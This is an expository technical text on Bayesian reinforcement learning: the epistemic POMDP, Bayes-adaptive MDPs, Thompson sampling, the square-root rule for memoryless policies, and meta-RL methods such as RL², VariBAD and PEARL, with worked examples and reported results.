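One way to rely less on the prior is to prepare for the worst case. Ni and colleagues contrast two objectives for an agent that knows only that the true environment belongs to a set of plausible ones. The Bayesian objective, which the epistemic POMDP uses, is to maximise the average return under the posterior:

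max over π of E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The robust objective is to maximise the return in the least favourable environment in the set:

max over π of min over M of J_M(π)

The robust objective needs no probabilities, although someone still has to decide which environments are plausible enough to include. It can also be too cautious. Suppose the zookeeper has a 99% chance of reading a new zoo's map correctly, but would misread it in at least one plausible environment. The robust policy is to peek, which succeeds 95% of the time, while the Bayesian policy is to use the map. Ni and colleagues note that most algorithms for learning from fixed datasets follow the robust principle in some form, and argue that this caution discourages an agent from trying actions that are rare in the data but might be better.

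### What the idea adds to Bayesian reinforcement learning

Bayesian reinforcement learning studies how to act well under a belief about which MDP one is in. Researchers in that field treated the unknown MDP as the hidden part of a POMDP long before Ghosh and colleagues, who cite work by Duff and Barto from 2002 for this step. *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), a paper on planning from fixed datasets, classifies the epistemic POMDP as an instance of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, an MDP whose state combines the physical state with the agent's belief about the environment. Ni and colleagues treat the two terms as names for the same problem.

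Ghosh and colleagues' contribution is to apply this model to a split between training and test. Earlier work mostly considered an agent that keeps learning in a single environment, where early mistakes are acceptable if they improve later performance. In Ghosh and colleagues' setting, training is over and only one test episode counts, so *Reflect-then-Plan* describes the difference as a focus on test-time performance.

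This changes which methods work well. Thompson sampling, a common approach in Bayesian reinforcement learning, draws one environment from the posterior, follows the optimal policy for it, and then updates the posterior. It explores enough to find a good policy in the long run. But if it draws only once per episode in the guessing game, it repeats the label that its sampled rule assigns. With probabilities of 0.6 for "T-shirt" and 0.4 for "coat", that label is correct only 52% of the time, so the expected return is −9.6, lower than the −8 from always guessing "T-shirt". Ghosh and colleagues therefore prefer policies that do well in the short term.

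*Beyond Markovian* (2025) applies the same reasoning to language models that solve problems in steps. It considers whether such a model should learn to reflect, meaning to go back over its earlier steps and try alternatives. In a known MDP with discounting or a fixed length, making a wrong step and correcting it is never better than taking the right step at once, because the correction takes extra tokens (units of text). Reflection may be equally good if extra tokens carry no penalty, but even then training may not produce it. The paper therefore models the problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which reflection, like the zookeeper's peeking, can be worth the extra tokens because the feedback reduces uncertainty about the environment.

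### Approximations and the role of memory

An exact solution requires the full posterior over environments, which Ghosh and colleagues say is out of reach in most interesting problems. They call their own method a crude approximation based on a small number of posterior samples. A policy that is optimal for a few sampled environments may fail in the true one if none of the samples resembles it.

Ni and colleagues approximate the posterior with an ensemble of separately trained neural networks, each of which predicts how the environment will respond to an action. On 12 datasets of simulated walking and running, their agent's average score fell from 80.1 with 100 networks to 71.6 with 20 and 65.9 with 5. This fits the idea that a better approximation produces a better policy. However, their algorithm also uses disagreement between the networks to decide when to stop a simulated run, so the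 drop may have more than one cause.

Memory should help if the agent can learn something useful about the environment during an episode, so they also compared agents with and without it. On the same 12 datasets, the agent with memory scored 80.1 and the memoryless one 75.8. On four datasets in which a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, the agent scored 43.2 with memory and 1.3 without. But on nine walking and running datasets from another benchmark, the memoryless agent scored slightly higher, 66.8 to 64.7.

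The epistemic POMDP is consistent with all three results, because memory helps only if the plausible environments require different actions and the agent can tell them apart in time. But this flexibility makes the explanation hard to refute. A stricter test would be to estimate in advance how much the plausible environments differ in each task, predict where memory should help, and compare the predictions with the agents' scores.

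## What the best policy does when the variant is unknown

An agent with a posterior over environments could in principle compute, before its test episode begins, the policy with the highest expected return. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, trace the idea that an agent should plan its own learning to a 1959 paper by Bellman and Kalaba. In that paper, each action changes both the physical state of the world and the agent's model of how the world works. Duff (2002), in *Optimal learning*, studied ways to compute such policies and used the now-standard name for the problem, the Bayes-adaptive MDP.

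### The belief as part of the state

Each state of a Bayes-adaptive MDP is a pair (s, b) of physical state and belief, where b(M) is the probability of candidate environment M. After taking action a and observing a reward r and a next state s′, the agent updates b to a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule, as in a latent MDP. To predict what an action will do, the agent averages the candidate environments' predictions, weighted by its belief:

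P(r, s′ | s, b, a) = Σ b(M) · T_M(s′ | s, a) · R_M(r | s, a)

Here R_M(r | s, a) is the probability of reward r in environment M. The agent can calculate this average and the new belief without knowing which environment is real. The enlarged problem is therefore a fully specified MDP, and its best attainable return satisfies a Bellman equation:

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σ P(r, s′ | s, b, a) · [ r + γ V(s′, b′) ]

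where the sum runs over the possible rewards and next states.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and Arumugam and Singh use a simpler version, in which the agent knows the reward function and has to learn only the transitions. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) allows both to be unknown, so its agent also learns from the rewards it receives.

The equation differs from the one for an ordinary MDP because V also depends on the belief b′ that an action leads to. An action with a low immediate reward can therefore be the best choice if it leaves the agent better informed, so the agent needs no separate exploration bonus. Zintgraf and colleagues write that a Bayes-optimal agent reduces its uncertainty only as far as this raises its return within the time available. That time can span several episodes if the agent keeps its belief between episodes. In Ghosh and colleagues'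 setting, it is a single test episode, which the agent begins with the belief P(M | D).

Take the guessing game from the FashionMNIST experiment, and suppose the posterior leaves two possible labels for a new image, "T-shirt" with probability 0.64 and "coat" with probability 0.36. A wrong guess costs 1 and rules out one label, so the agent is certain to be right on its next guess. Without discounting, the Bellman equation compares two actions:

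- Guessing "T-shirt" first has a value of 0.64 × 0 + 0.36 × (−1 + 0) = −0.36.
- Guessing "coat" first has a value of 0.36 × 0 + 0.64 × (−1 + 0) = −0.64.

The best policy guesses "T-shirt", switches to "coat" if that fails, and makes 0.36 wrong guesses on average. An agent that knew the label would make none. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012) note in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* that a Bayes-optimal policy can never be expected to outperform the optimal policy for the known environment, and that the two are equal if the prior allows only the true model.

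### Why exact solutions are rarely possible

The two-label game is easy because one guess resolves all the uncertainty. In most problems, the agent might reach an enormous number of beliefs. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, point out that this number grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a simple finite MDP. With 10 states and 4 actions, each step can turn out in 40 ways, so there are about 10³² possible histories of 20 steps. Many of them lead to the same belief, because the belief depends on how often each transition occurred and not on the order. Guez and colleagues say that counting transitions considerably reduces the number of states, but the problem usually remains too large.

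Restricting the agent to a short list of candidate environments helps less than one might expect. Arumugam and Singh analyse this case by rounding beliefs to a grid, so that the number of hyperstates, their term for pairs of physical state and belief, is finite. The standard method for solving MDPs, value iteration, then takes time proportional to

(hyperstates) × (actions) × (physical states) × (candidate environments) × (steps)

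With ten candidate environments, rounding probabilities to the nearest 0.1 gives 92,378 possible beliefs for every physical state. Rounding to the nearest 0.01 gives about 4.3 trillion.

Arumugam and Singh argue that the problem can be easier than the size of this calculation implies. They define the information horizon as the worst-case number of steps before the agent knows which environment it is in. From then on, it can follow the optimal policy for that environment without planning over beliefs. The two-label game has an information horizon of one step, so extending the game from 20 steps to 2,000 would not make it harder to solve.

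Zintgraf and colleagues list two obstacles besides planning. A developer typically doesn't know how to parameterise the true rewards and transitions, and the belief update is often intractable. For a game played from screen images, even writing down a probability for every possible set of rules is impractical.

Bandits are an important exception. A bandit is an MDP with a single state, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions ("arms") with unknown rewards. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe bandits as a subclass whose optimal learning strategies are relatively efficient to compute. The optimal strategy computes a Gittins index for each arm, which reflects both the arm's expected reward and the value of learning more about it, and chooses the arm with the highest index.

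For larger problems, Guez and colleagues approximate the Bayes-optimal policy with a tree search that looks ahead from the agent's current situation. Each simulation draws one environment from the posterior and plays an episode in it. The search stores the results by history, so the simulated agent cannot base its actions on which environment was drawn. Averaging over many simulations estimates each action's value under the agent's actual uncertainty. Guez and colleagues prove that these estimates lead to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of simulations grows.

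They tested the method on four small benchmark problems. In a maze, it earned a total reward of 965 with at most 1.5 seconds of planning per step, while the best earlier result they list was 818. On a simpler problem with two loops of states, it scored 387.6, while a much cruder method with an exploration bonus scored 386. Careful planning over beliefs therefore made a large difference in one problem and almost none in the other. The search also needs a posterior from which it can draw environments, which is hard for a neural network trained on images to provide. In deep reinforcement learning, it is more common to train a policy with memory to approximate the Bayes-optimal one.

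### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling avoids planning over beliefs by acting on a single environment drawn from the posterior. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyse a version that makes one draw per episode, so the agent solves only one ordinary MDP each episode. The agent explores because different draws lead it to try different policies, and it explores less as the posterior narrows. But it acts as if it were certain that the sampled environment is the real one, so it never takes an action in order to learn. Osband and colleagues say in a footnote that the method is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of Bayes-optimal behaviour.

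Osband and colleagues prove that its expected total loss relative to an agent that knows the environment grows no faster than τS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors, where τ is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps over all episodes. The bound on the average loss per step therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so a hundred times as much experience divides it by ten. For a single episode, however, the bound is uninformative, because rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, so an agent can lose at most τ, and the formula gives a larger number.

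Zintgraf and colleagues compare a Bayes-optimal agent with one that uses Thompson sampling, each searching a grid for a hidden goal. The Bayes-optimal agent sweeps through the possible cells in an efficient order until it finds the goal. The Thompson sampling agent picks a possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and picks another if the goal is elsewhere, so it often crosses cells it has already checked. In a test over six episodes of 15 steps each, the Bayes-optimal agent needed only two episodes to match the performance of an agent that knew where the goal was, while the Thompson sampling agent needed all six.

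How often the agent draws a new environment also matters. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) shows that drawing once per episode can be better by an arbitrarily large margin than drawing at every step. For example, an agent looking for a goal at one end of a long corridor has to keep walking in one direction to learn anything. If it draws a new environment at every step, it may keep turning around and stay near the middle.

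In the guessing game, the opposite is true. With one draw per episode, the agent picks the wrong label with probability 2 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.46 and never corrects it, for an average of 9.2 wrong guesses. If it updates its belief and draws again after an error, its second guess is always right, so it makes only 0.46 wrong guesses on average. This is close to the Bayes-optimal 0.36. The gap remains because the agent sometimes starts with the less likely label, which has no benefit here.

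### Elimination and the square-root rule

With more than two labels, an agent that eliminates wrong guesses must also choose the order in which to try the labels. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it should try them from most to least probable. Repeating a wrong guess only loses reward, so the best policy tries each label at most once. Suppose it tries a label with probability p in position i and a more probable label, with probability q, in a later position j. A correct guess in position k comes after k − 1 wrong ones, so swapping the two labels reduces the expected number of wrong guesses by (q − p)(j − i). Such a swap can improve any order that isn't descending in probability. The result also holds with discounting.

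A memoryless policy cannot eliminate anything, because the image looks the same after an error. It has to name each label y with a fixed probability π(y) at every step. If y is the true label, the average number of wrong guesses before the first correct one is 1/π(y) − 1. (For the same reason, a die shows an average of five other numbers before its first six.) Writing p(y) for the posterior probability of label y, and assuming no discounting and no step limit, the expected number of wrong guesses is

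E(π) = Σ p(y)/π(y) − 1

The task is to choose the probabilities π(y), which must add up to 1, so that this sum is as small as possible. Raising π(y) by a small amount δ reduces the term for y by about δ · p(y)/π(y)². At the minimum, the agent cannot gain by moving probability from one label to another, so p(y)/π(y)² must be the same for every label. It follows that π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y):

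π(y) = √p(y) / Σ √p(y′)

Substituting this back gives a minimum of (Σ √p(y))² − 1.

In the example, the square roots of 0.64 and 0.36 are 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4. The best memoryless policy therefore guesses "T-shirt" with probability 0.8/1.4 = 0.571 and "coat" with probability 0.429, and makes 1.4² − 1 = 0.96 wrong guesses on average. Guessing uniformly averages 1 wrong guess. So does guessing each label with its posterior probability, because every term p(y)/π(y) then equals 1. Always guessing "T-shirt" is wrong with probability 0.36 and then makes 20 wrong guesses, for an average of 7.2.

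| Policy for labels with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36 | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Eliminate, likelier label first | 0.36 |
| Thompson sampling, new draw after each error | 0.46 |
| Best memoryless policy (0.571 and 0.429) | 0.96 |
| Guess labels with probabilities 0.64 and 0.36 | 1 |
| Guess uniformly | 1 |
| Always guess the likelier label (20-step limit) | 7.2 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw per episode (20-step limit) | 9.2 |

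Almost all of the improvement over the deterministic policy comes from choosing actions at random. Using the optimal probabilities instead of a coin toss lowers the average by only 0.04, while adding memory lowers it by a further 0.6.

The square-root rule depends on the agent having plenty of attempts. With two labels, the formula Ghosh and colleagues derive for the discounted return implies that the best memoryless policy randomises only if the discount factor exceeds 1 − √(p₂/p₁), where p₁ is the larger probability. In the example, this threshold is 0.25. Below it, later guesses add so little to the return that the agent should always name the more likely label, as an ordinary classifier does.

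A step limit has a similar effect, though it makes no practical difference in the two-label example, where 20 consecutive errors are extremely unlikely under the square-root rule. Suppose instead there are ten labels, one with probability 0.91 and nine with probability 0.01 each. Under a 20-step limit, the square-root rule makes about 1.9 wrong guesses on average, slightly more than the 1.8 from always naming the most likely label. An agent that rules out each label after a wrong guess averages 0.45.

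### Policies that are optimal in most environments

A policy trained in one plausible environment, or in many, can do poorly in the real one. Ghosh and colleagues show this with two small examples in which the environments differ only in their rewards.

Their Proposition B.1 states that a policy can be optimal with probability as close to 1 as one likes and still do worse than acting at random. The proof uses two environments, A and B, with the actions "stay" and "switch". Staying always earns 0. Switching earns 1 per step in environment A and −c in environment B. Let ε be the probability of environment B. Always switching is optimal in environment A, and so with probability 1 − ε. Its expected reward per step is

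(1 − ε) · 1 − ε · c = 1 − (c + 1)ε

An agent that chooses between the two actions by coin toss earns half as much on average as one that always switches. If c is greater than 1/ε − 1, both averages are negative, so the random agent does better. With ε = 0.01 and c = 199, for example, always switching is optimal with 99% probability but loses 1 per step on average, while the coin toss loses 0.5.

The coin toss is only a weak baseline, since always staying loses nothing. The example depends on a very large penalty in an unlikely environment. If the penalty for an error is about as large as the reward for a success, a policy that is optimal with 99% probability does well. The proposition therefore matters most for tasks where a rare mistake carries a large penalty, and a developer cannot judge a policy by the fraction of environments in which it is optimal.

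In Proposition B.2, the best memoryless policy takes an action that is optimal in none of the environments. Environments A and B are now equally likely, and there are two ways to switch:

| Action | Reward in A | Reward in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Switch 2 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

An agent that knew the environment would always choose one of the two switches and earn 1 per step. A memoryless agent that doesn't know loses 0.5 on average each time it switches, so its best policy is to stay. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that no way of combining the optimal policies for A and B can produce the best memoryless policy, because neither policy ever stays. This is a problem for any algorithm that trains separate policies in sampled environments and then merges them.

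### The value of a probe

Staying is the best policy in Proposition B.2 only for an agent that cannot learn from its rewards. Suppose the agent can see and remember them. It can then try "switch 1" once. If it earns 1, it is in environment A and should continue with "switch 1". If it earns −2, it is in environment B and should use "switch 2" from then on. The probe costs 0.5 on average, and the agent earns 1 on every later step whichever environment it is in. Its expected return is

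−0.5 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −0.5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Probing is better than staying, which earns 0, if the discount factor γ is greater than 1/3. With γ = 0.9, the return from probing is 8.5, compared with 10 for an agent that knows the environment from the start. In an undiscounted episode, probing is worthwhile if at least two steps remain.

The same reasoning applies to the example for Proposition B.1. Switching once loses 1 on average, and the agent then earns 1 per step with 99% probability, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the expected return from switching is −1 + 0.99 × 9 ≈ 7.9. This average includes a 1% chance of losing 199 on the first step. Someone who cannot accept that risk needs an objective other than expected return.

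These probes require the agent's history to include rewards, but Ghosh and colleagues' definition of the epistemic POMDP leaves them out. The two environments in Proposition B.2 have the same transitions, so the agent can't tell from the sequence of states which one it is in. Under that definition, memory therefore doesn't help, and always staying is the best policy, with or without memory. If the agent observes its rewards, always staying is best only among memoryless policies.

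Ni and colleagues tested this kind of behaviour in a two-armed bandit. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the training data covered only that arm. An agent trained to maximise its average return over plausible values for the other arm learned to try it briefly at test time and then commit to the better one. A cautious agent, trained with a large penalty for uncertainty, always chose the familiar arm. The first agent earned slightly less than the cautious one when the unfamiliar arm was worse and clearly more when it was better.

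The asymmetry arises because the agent can stop pulling the unfamiliar arm. Each test episode lasted 100 steps. If the unfamiliar arm gives a reward with probability 0.3, ten trial pulls earn 2 fewer rewards on average than the familiar arm would. If the probability is 0.7, pulling it for all 100 steps earns 20 more on average.

Ghosh and colleagues claim in their main text that the Bayes-optimal policy may take actions that are suboptimal in every plausible environment, which is a broader claim than Proposition B.2 supports. The probe is not such an action, because "switch 1" is the right action in environment A. But the claim is true for agents with memory too, as a small change to the example shows. Add an action "look" that reduces reward by 0.1 and moves the agent briefly to one of two visibly different states, depending on the environment. Looking is never optimal for an agent that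 knows which environment it is in. For an agent that doesn't know, looking provides the same information as the probe and loses 0.4 less reward on average, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the Bayes-optimal policy looks first. Looking also works for an agent that cannot see its rewards, since the two states look different. The robot zookeeper's peeking through windows is an action of this kind.

### When randomness can replace memory

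Many training algorithms already make policies somewhat random. Entropy regularisation, for example, adds a bonus to the training objective that is larger the more evenly a policy spreads its choices. The bonus is the entropy of the policy:

H(π) = −Σ π(a) ln π(a)

Because the best memoryless policy is often random, this bonus can sometimes produce the right behaviour without any explicit estimate of uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues show that this can happen in a special case (Proposition B.3), but that the bonus can also fail badly (Proposition B.4).

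Proposition B.3, which relies on a lemma by Eysenbach and Levine, concerns the guessing game for a single image. It compares this game with a simpler training problem, in which the agent chooses an action k, receives a reward r_k, and the episode ends. Maximising expected reward plus entropy in the simpler problem gives

π(k) = exp(r_k) / Σ exp(r_j)

In the guessing game, the best memoryless policy chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability. The entropy-regularised agent chooses label k with probability proportional to exp(r_k), so the two policies are identical if the posterior probability of label k is proportional to exp(2r_k). For posterior probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, r₁ must exceed r₂ by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Both policies then choose the two labels with probabilities 0.571 and 0.429.

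The match depends on the weight of the entropy bonus as well as the rewards. Doubling that weight would change the probabilities to 0.536 and 0.464. To choose suitable rewards for a new image, the developer would also have to know the posterior, which entropy regularisation was supposed to make unnecessary. Ghosh and colleagues mention that Eysenbach and Levine extend the result to problems where the agent must reach an unknown goal state, but their extension also requires a particular posterior.

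Proposition B.4 uses a tree in which the agent chooses left or right n times in a row. The goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right of the bottom level. Reaching it earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Reaching any other position at the bottom earns nothing and returns the agent to the top. The best memoryless policy picks left or right with equal probability at the top and keeps going in that direction, so each descent succeeds with probability 1/2. The agent doesn't need memory to do this because its position in the tree shows which direction it chose at the top.

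Now suppose the policy is random at every level. It tosses a coin at the top, and at each lower level it continues in the same direction with probability 0.9. A descent succeeds with probability

½ × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

This is 0.19 for a tree with 10 choices and 0.003 for a tree with 50. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the tree gets deeper, any such policy's advantage over uniformly random choices becomes negligible compared with the best memoryless policy's advantage over them.

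A deterministic policy also fails, because it makes the same choices on every descent and so can reach only one of the two possible goals. With a discount factor of 0.999 and 50 choices, the expected return is 0.91 for the best memoryless policy, 0.48 for the best deterministic policy, and 0.05 for the policy with 10% randomness at each lower level. With 10 choices, the three returns are 0.98, 0.50 and 0.95, so the same amount of randomness does little harm. Randomness in the wrong places is therefore most damaging in tasks that require a long sequence of correct actions.

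The proposition covers policies whose entropy is above some fixed level in every state. An entropy bonus does not strictly guarantee this, because it leaves less randomness where one action has a much higher estimated return than the others. But those estimates come from the training variants, which the agent may know perfectly, so the amount of randomness left after training need not match the agent's uncertainty in a new variant. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the best memoryless policy requires this match.

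An agent with memory can go left on the first descent and right on the second, so it always reaches the goal within two descents without randomising in the tree. It doesn't need to see its reward either, because being back at the top shows that the first attempt failed. With 50 choices, its expected return is 0.93, compared with 0.91 for the best memoryless policy. Memory helps more in the guessing game with two labels, where it reduces the expected number of wrong guesses from 0.96 to 0.36. It helps less in the tree because the discount factor is so close to 1 that a few extra descents barely reduce the return.

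## Training a policy to infer the variant

An agent can follow a Bayes-optimal policy without applying Bayes' rule. Meta-reinforcement learning searches for such a policy by trial and error. The developer assembles a distribution of training tasks, each a variant of the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with memory to maximize reward across all of them.

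### RL²

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, use a recurrent neural network as the policy. Such a network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Training repeats this procedure:

1. Draw an MDP from the task distribution and reset the hidden state.
2. At each step, give the network the current state, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. The network updates its hidden state and chooses an action.
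3. When an episode ends, return the agent to a starting state of the same MDP, but keep the hidden state.
4. After n episodes, which together form a trial, discard the hidden state and draw a new MDP.
5. After many trials, adjust the network's weights to increase the total reward per trial.

The weights change slowly over many trials, while the hidden state changes at every step and stores information about the current task. At test time the weights stay fixed, so any learning happens in the hidden state. The agent has an incentive to explore because the objective covers the whole trial. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this incentive implicit because the objective does not explicitly reward exploration, but an agent that learns about its task early gets more reward in later episodes.

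In a maze experiment by Duan and colleagues, an agent that saw only camera images found a target faster in its second episode in a maze than in its first. It trained on 1,000 combinations of layout and target position in small mazes and was tested on 1,000 new ones. Its successful runs averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and it found the target more than 99% of the time in both. In larger mazes than it had trained on, the average fell from 180 steps to 152. But the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. These figures come from the best training run, and Duan and colleagues note that performance varied greatly with the network's initial weights.

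### Why the best policy is Bayes-optimal

Let p(M) be the probability of drawing task M. RL² maximises the return per trial, averaged over these draws, and the policy never receives M. This is the objective of a latent MDP, with a trial in place of an episode. The history determines a belief about the task. The policy's action probabilities do not affect this belief, because the policy sees only the history, so they are the same for every task and cancel in Bayes' rule. The best action after each history is therefore the optimal action in the Bayes-adaptive MDP with p(M) as its starting belief, so a policy that maximises the training objective is Bayes-optimal for this prior. The developer needs to draw tasks from the prior but does not need to write it down.

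Information about the variant is more useful in longer trials. The same algorithm should therefore teach the robot on the dry or icy floor to test the floor if it trains on 20-step trials, but to walk slowly throughout if it trains on six-step trials.

For this to work, the network must be able to represent the best policy, training must find it, and the test tasks must come from p(M). Even then, the developer may not want that policy. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents are indifferent to risk and treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the probabilities involved. Such an agent would take the earlier gamble with a 1% chance of losing 199. The paper changes the training procedure to produce agents that are sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

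### VariBAD

In RL², nothing requires the hidden state to resemble a belief. VariBAD (variational Bayes-adaptive deep RL), the method that Zintgraf and colleagues propose, trains part of the network specifically to represent one. It describes each task by a short vector m, whose meaning the network works out for itself, and has three components:

- The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the history up to step t, written τ_t, and outputs a probability distribution q(m | τ_t). This is the agent's approximate belief about the task. If the distribution is Gaussian, a mean and a standard deviation for each element of m describe it fully.
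- The decoder takes a value of m and predicts the next state and reward for any state and action. All tasks share one decoder, so the differences between them have to appear in m.
- The policy takes the current state and the parameters of q(m | τ_t), and chooses an action.

The encoder and decoder learn together by maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For step t it is

ELBO_t = E[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL( q(m | τ_t) ‖ q(m | τ_t₋₁) )

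Here τ contains all the states and rewards of the trial, and the expectation is over values of m drawn from q(m | τ_t). The first term is high if the decoder predicts the whole trial well, including steps after t that the encoder has not yet received, so a good belief has to capture what the past implies about the rest of the task. The second term subtracts the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the new belief and the previous one. This penalizes changes to the belief unless they improve the predictions. The ELBO is called a lower bound because it can never exceed the log-probability that the model assigns to the trial, which is too hard to compute directly.

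The full objective adds the ELBO terms for all steps, with a weight λ, to the policy's expected return:

J + λ Σ ELBO_t

Zintgraf and colleagues found that the encoder didn't usually need to learn from the reward objective, so they trained the policy separately from the encoder and decoder. The agent does not use the decoder at test time. Without the decoder and the ELBO, the method reduces to RL².

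In the grid with a hidden goal, variBAD performed as well from the third episode onwards as an agent that knew the goal. The Bayes-optimal agent reached that level one episode earlier. The decoder also showed the agent's belief. Its predicted probability of reward fell to zero for cells the agent had searched, and once the agent found the goal, the variance of the belief dropped almost to zero.

### PEARL and acting on one guess

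PEARL, introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou et al., 2019), also has an encoder that infers a distribution over a task vector, called z. The encoder ignores the order of the agent's experiences, because in an MDP each transition is evidence about the task regardless of when it occurs. But the policy uses a single z, sampled from the distribution, for a whole episode. The agent then updates the distribution and samples again. Rakelly and colleagues describe this as a meta-learned form of posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling.

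A policy that receives only a sample from the belief can't distinguish a confident guess from an uncertain one. On the dry or icy floor, half of PEARL's first guesses would be "icy", and the robot would walk slowly for 20 steps and earn 4. The other half would be "dry", and the robot would use the fast gait for 20 steps, which earns 20 on a dry floor and −100 on ice. The average return is −18. A policy that receives the full belief can test the floor with one fast step and earn 9.4 on average.

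PEARL's policy treats z as part of the state, so during training it can learn from old experience stored in memory. Rakelly and colleagues report that this reduced the training experience needed by a factor of 20 to 100 on six simulated control problems.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robots that had to run in an unknown direction or at an unknown speed, or whose physical parameters varied. Only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL didn't begin to do well until the third, which is too late for an agent with only one test episode. Two of the four problems had only two tasks, running forwards and running backwards, and the agents had trained on both. The results on those two problems measure how fast an agent can identify a familiar task and provide no evidence about new tasks.

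### Comparing trained agents with the optimum

Bandits allow a direct test, because the Gittins index provides a benchmark. Duan and colleagues drew each arm's reward probability uniformly between 0 and 1 and averaged the total reward over 1,000 bandits:

| Arms | Pulls | Random | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
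| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² can score slightly higher than the Gittins index in short trials because the index is optimal for an endless discounted problem, and Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. In the longest trials with the most arms, RL² was clearly worse. The same network design matched the Gittins score when trained to imitate the Gittins agent, so it could represent a better policy than the one reinforcement learning found.

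*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) made a more detailed comparison on 14 tasks. In ten, a recurrent network had to predict the next observation, such as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with a new draw of the unknown quantities from a known prior. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task and tested them on 500 episodes. For prediction, they measured how far the network's probabilities were from the exact Bayesian ones. For bandits, they compared rewards, since several policies can be optimal.

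The trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the Bayes-optimal agents in both kinds of task. Networks without a hidden state, which saw only a window of recent steps, did much worse when the window was short.

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks work like Bayesian agents internally. A Bayesian agent that predicts coin tosses needs to keep only the number of heads and tails. The researchers trained a second network to translate the hidden state into such counts, and the Bayesian agent's output from the translated state closely matched the original network's output. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the network stores more than it needs. For example, it may have different hidden states for heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which give a Bayesian agent the same counts.

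The similarity of the internal states is weak evidence by itself. Even untrained networks often had hidden states that translated well into counts, since a large random network tends to map each history to a different state. The match in outputs is stronger evidence because it appeared only after training.

These tasks were small enough to solve exactly, and the networks received fresh tasks throughout training. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in more complex problems the network may be unable to implement the best policy, or training may not converge to it.

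### Recognising a training task

Many developers have only a fixed set of N tasks. The training objective is then an average over those tasks, and the policy that maximises it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that assigns probability 1/N to each of them and zero to every other task. This policy only needs to identify which of the N tasks it is in and carry out a stored solution, so the objective doesn't reward learning how to explore an unfamiliar task.

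Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues demonstrated this with Procgen's maze game in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023). They hid the walls and the goal, so the agent could find a wall only by trying to move into it. A recurrent policy trained on 128 of these mazes solved 85% of them, but in new mazes it succeeded about as often as a policy that moves at random.

Identifying one of 128 equally likely mazes takes at least seven yes-or-no observations, because 2⁷ = 128, so a few attempted moves can reveal a lot about which training maze the agent is in. Systematically following the walls would have worked in new mazes too, but it takes longer than recalling a known route, so an objective that discounts later rewards favours recall. In a new maze, the agent soon has a history that no training maze could have produced. Training gave it no reward for handling such a history well, so its behaviour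 from then on depends largely on how the network happens to generalise.

Hiding the walls removes information that might have helped the agent in new mazes. But memory can also hurt when the maze is visible. Zisselman and colleagues found that agents trained for reward on ordinary Procgen levels generalised worse when given memory. Memory worked better in policies trained purely to explore, which became part of their ExpGen method.

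Duan and colleagues' agent, by contrast, did well in new mazes after training on 1,000. This doesn't mean the threshold lies between 128 and 1,000, because the two experiments also differed in other ways. Duan and colleagues' agent could see the walls in front of it, so it could use the same search strategy in every maze, and the maze sizes and training algorithms were different.

### How many training tasks are enough

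Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, derive bounds on the number of training tasks needed to keep the loss small. The loss is the difference in expected return on a new task between the trained policy and the Bayes-optimal one. They assume that training and test tasks are drawn independently from the same distribution, that there are finitely many states, actions and possible reward values, that the agent can practise on the training tasks without limit, and that it finds the exact optimum of its training objective.

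Their first bound follows from counting policies. Let C be the largest reward or cost per step, T the number of steps and G the number of deterministic history-dependent policies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ C·T·√( 2 ln(2G/δ) / N )

The bound is of little use when G is this large. The logarithm of its size grows roughly as (states × actions × reward values)ᵀ, because a policy can choose a separate action for every history. With 10 states, 5 actions, 2 reward values and only 10 steps, N would have to exceed 10²⁰ for the bound to fall below C·T, the largest possible loss.

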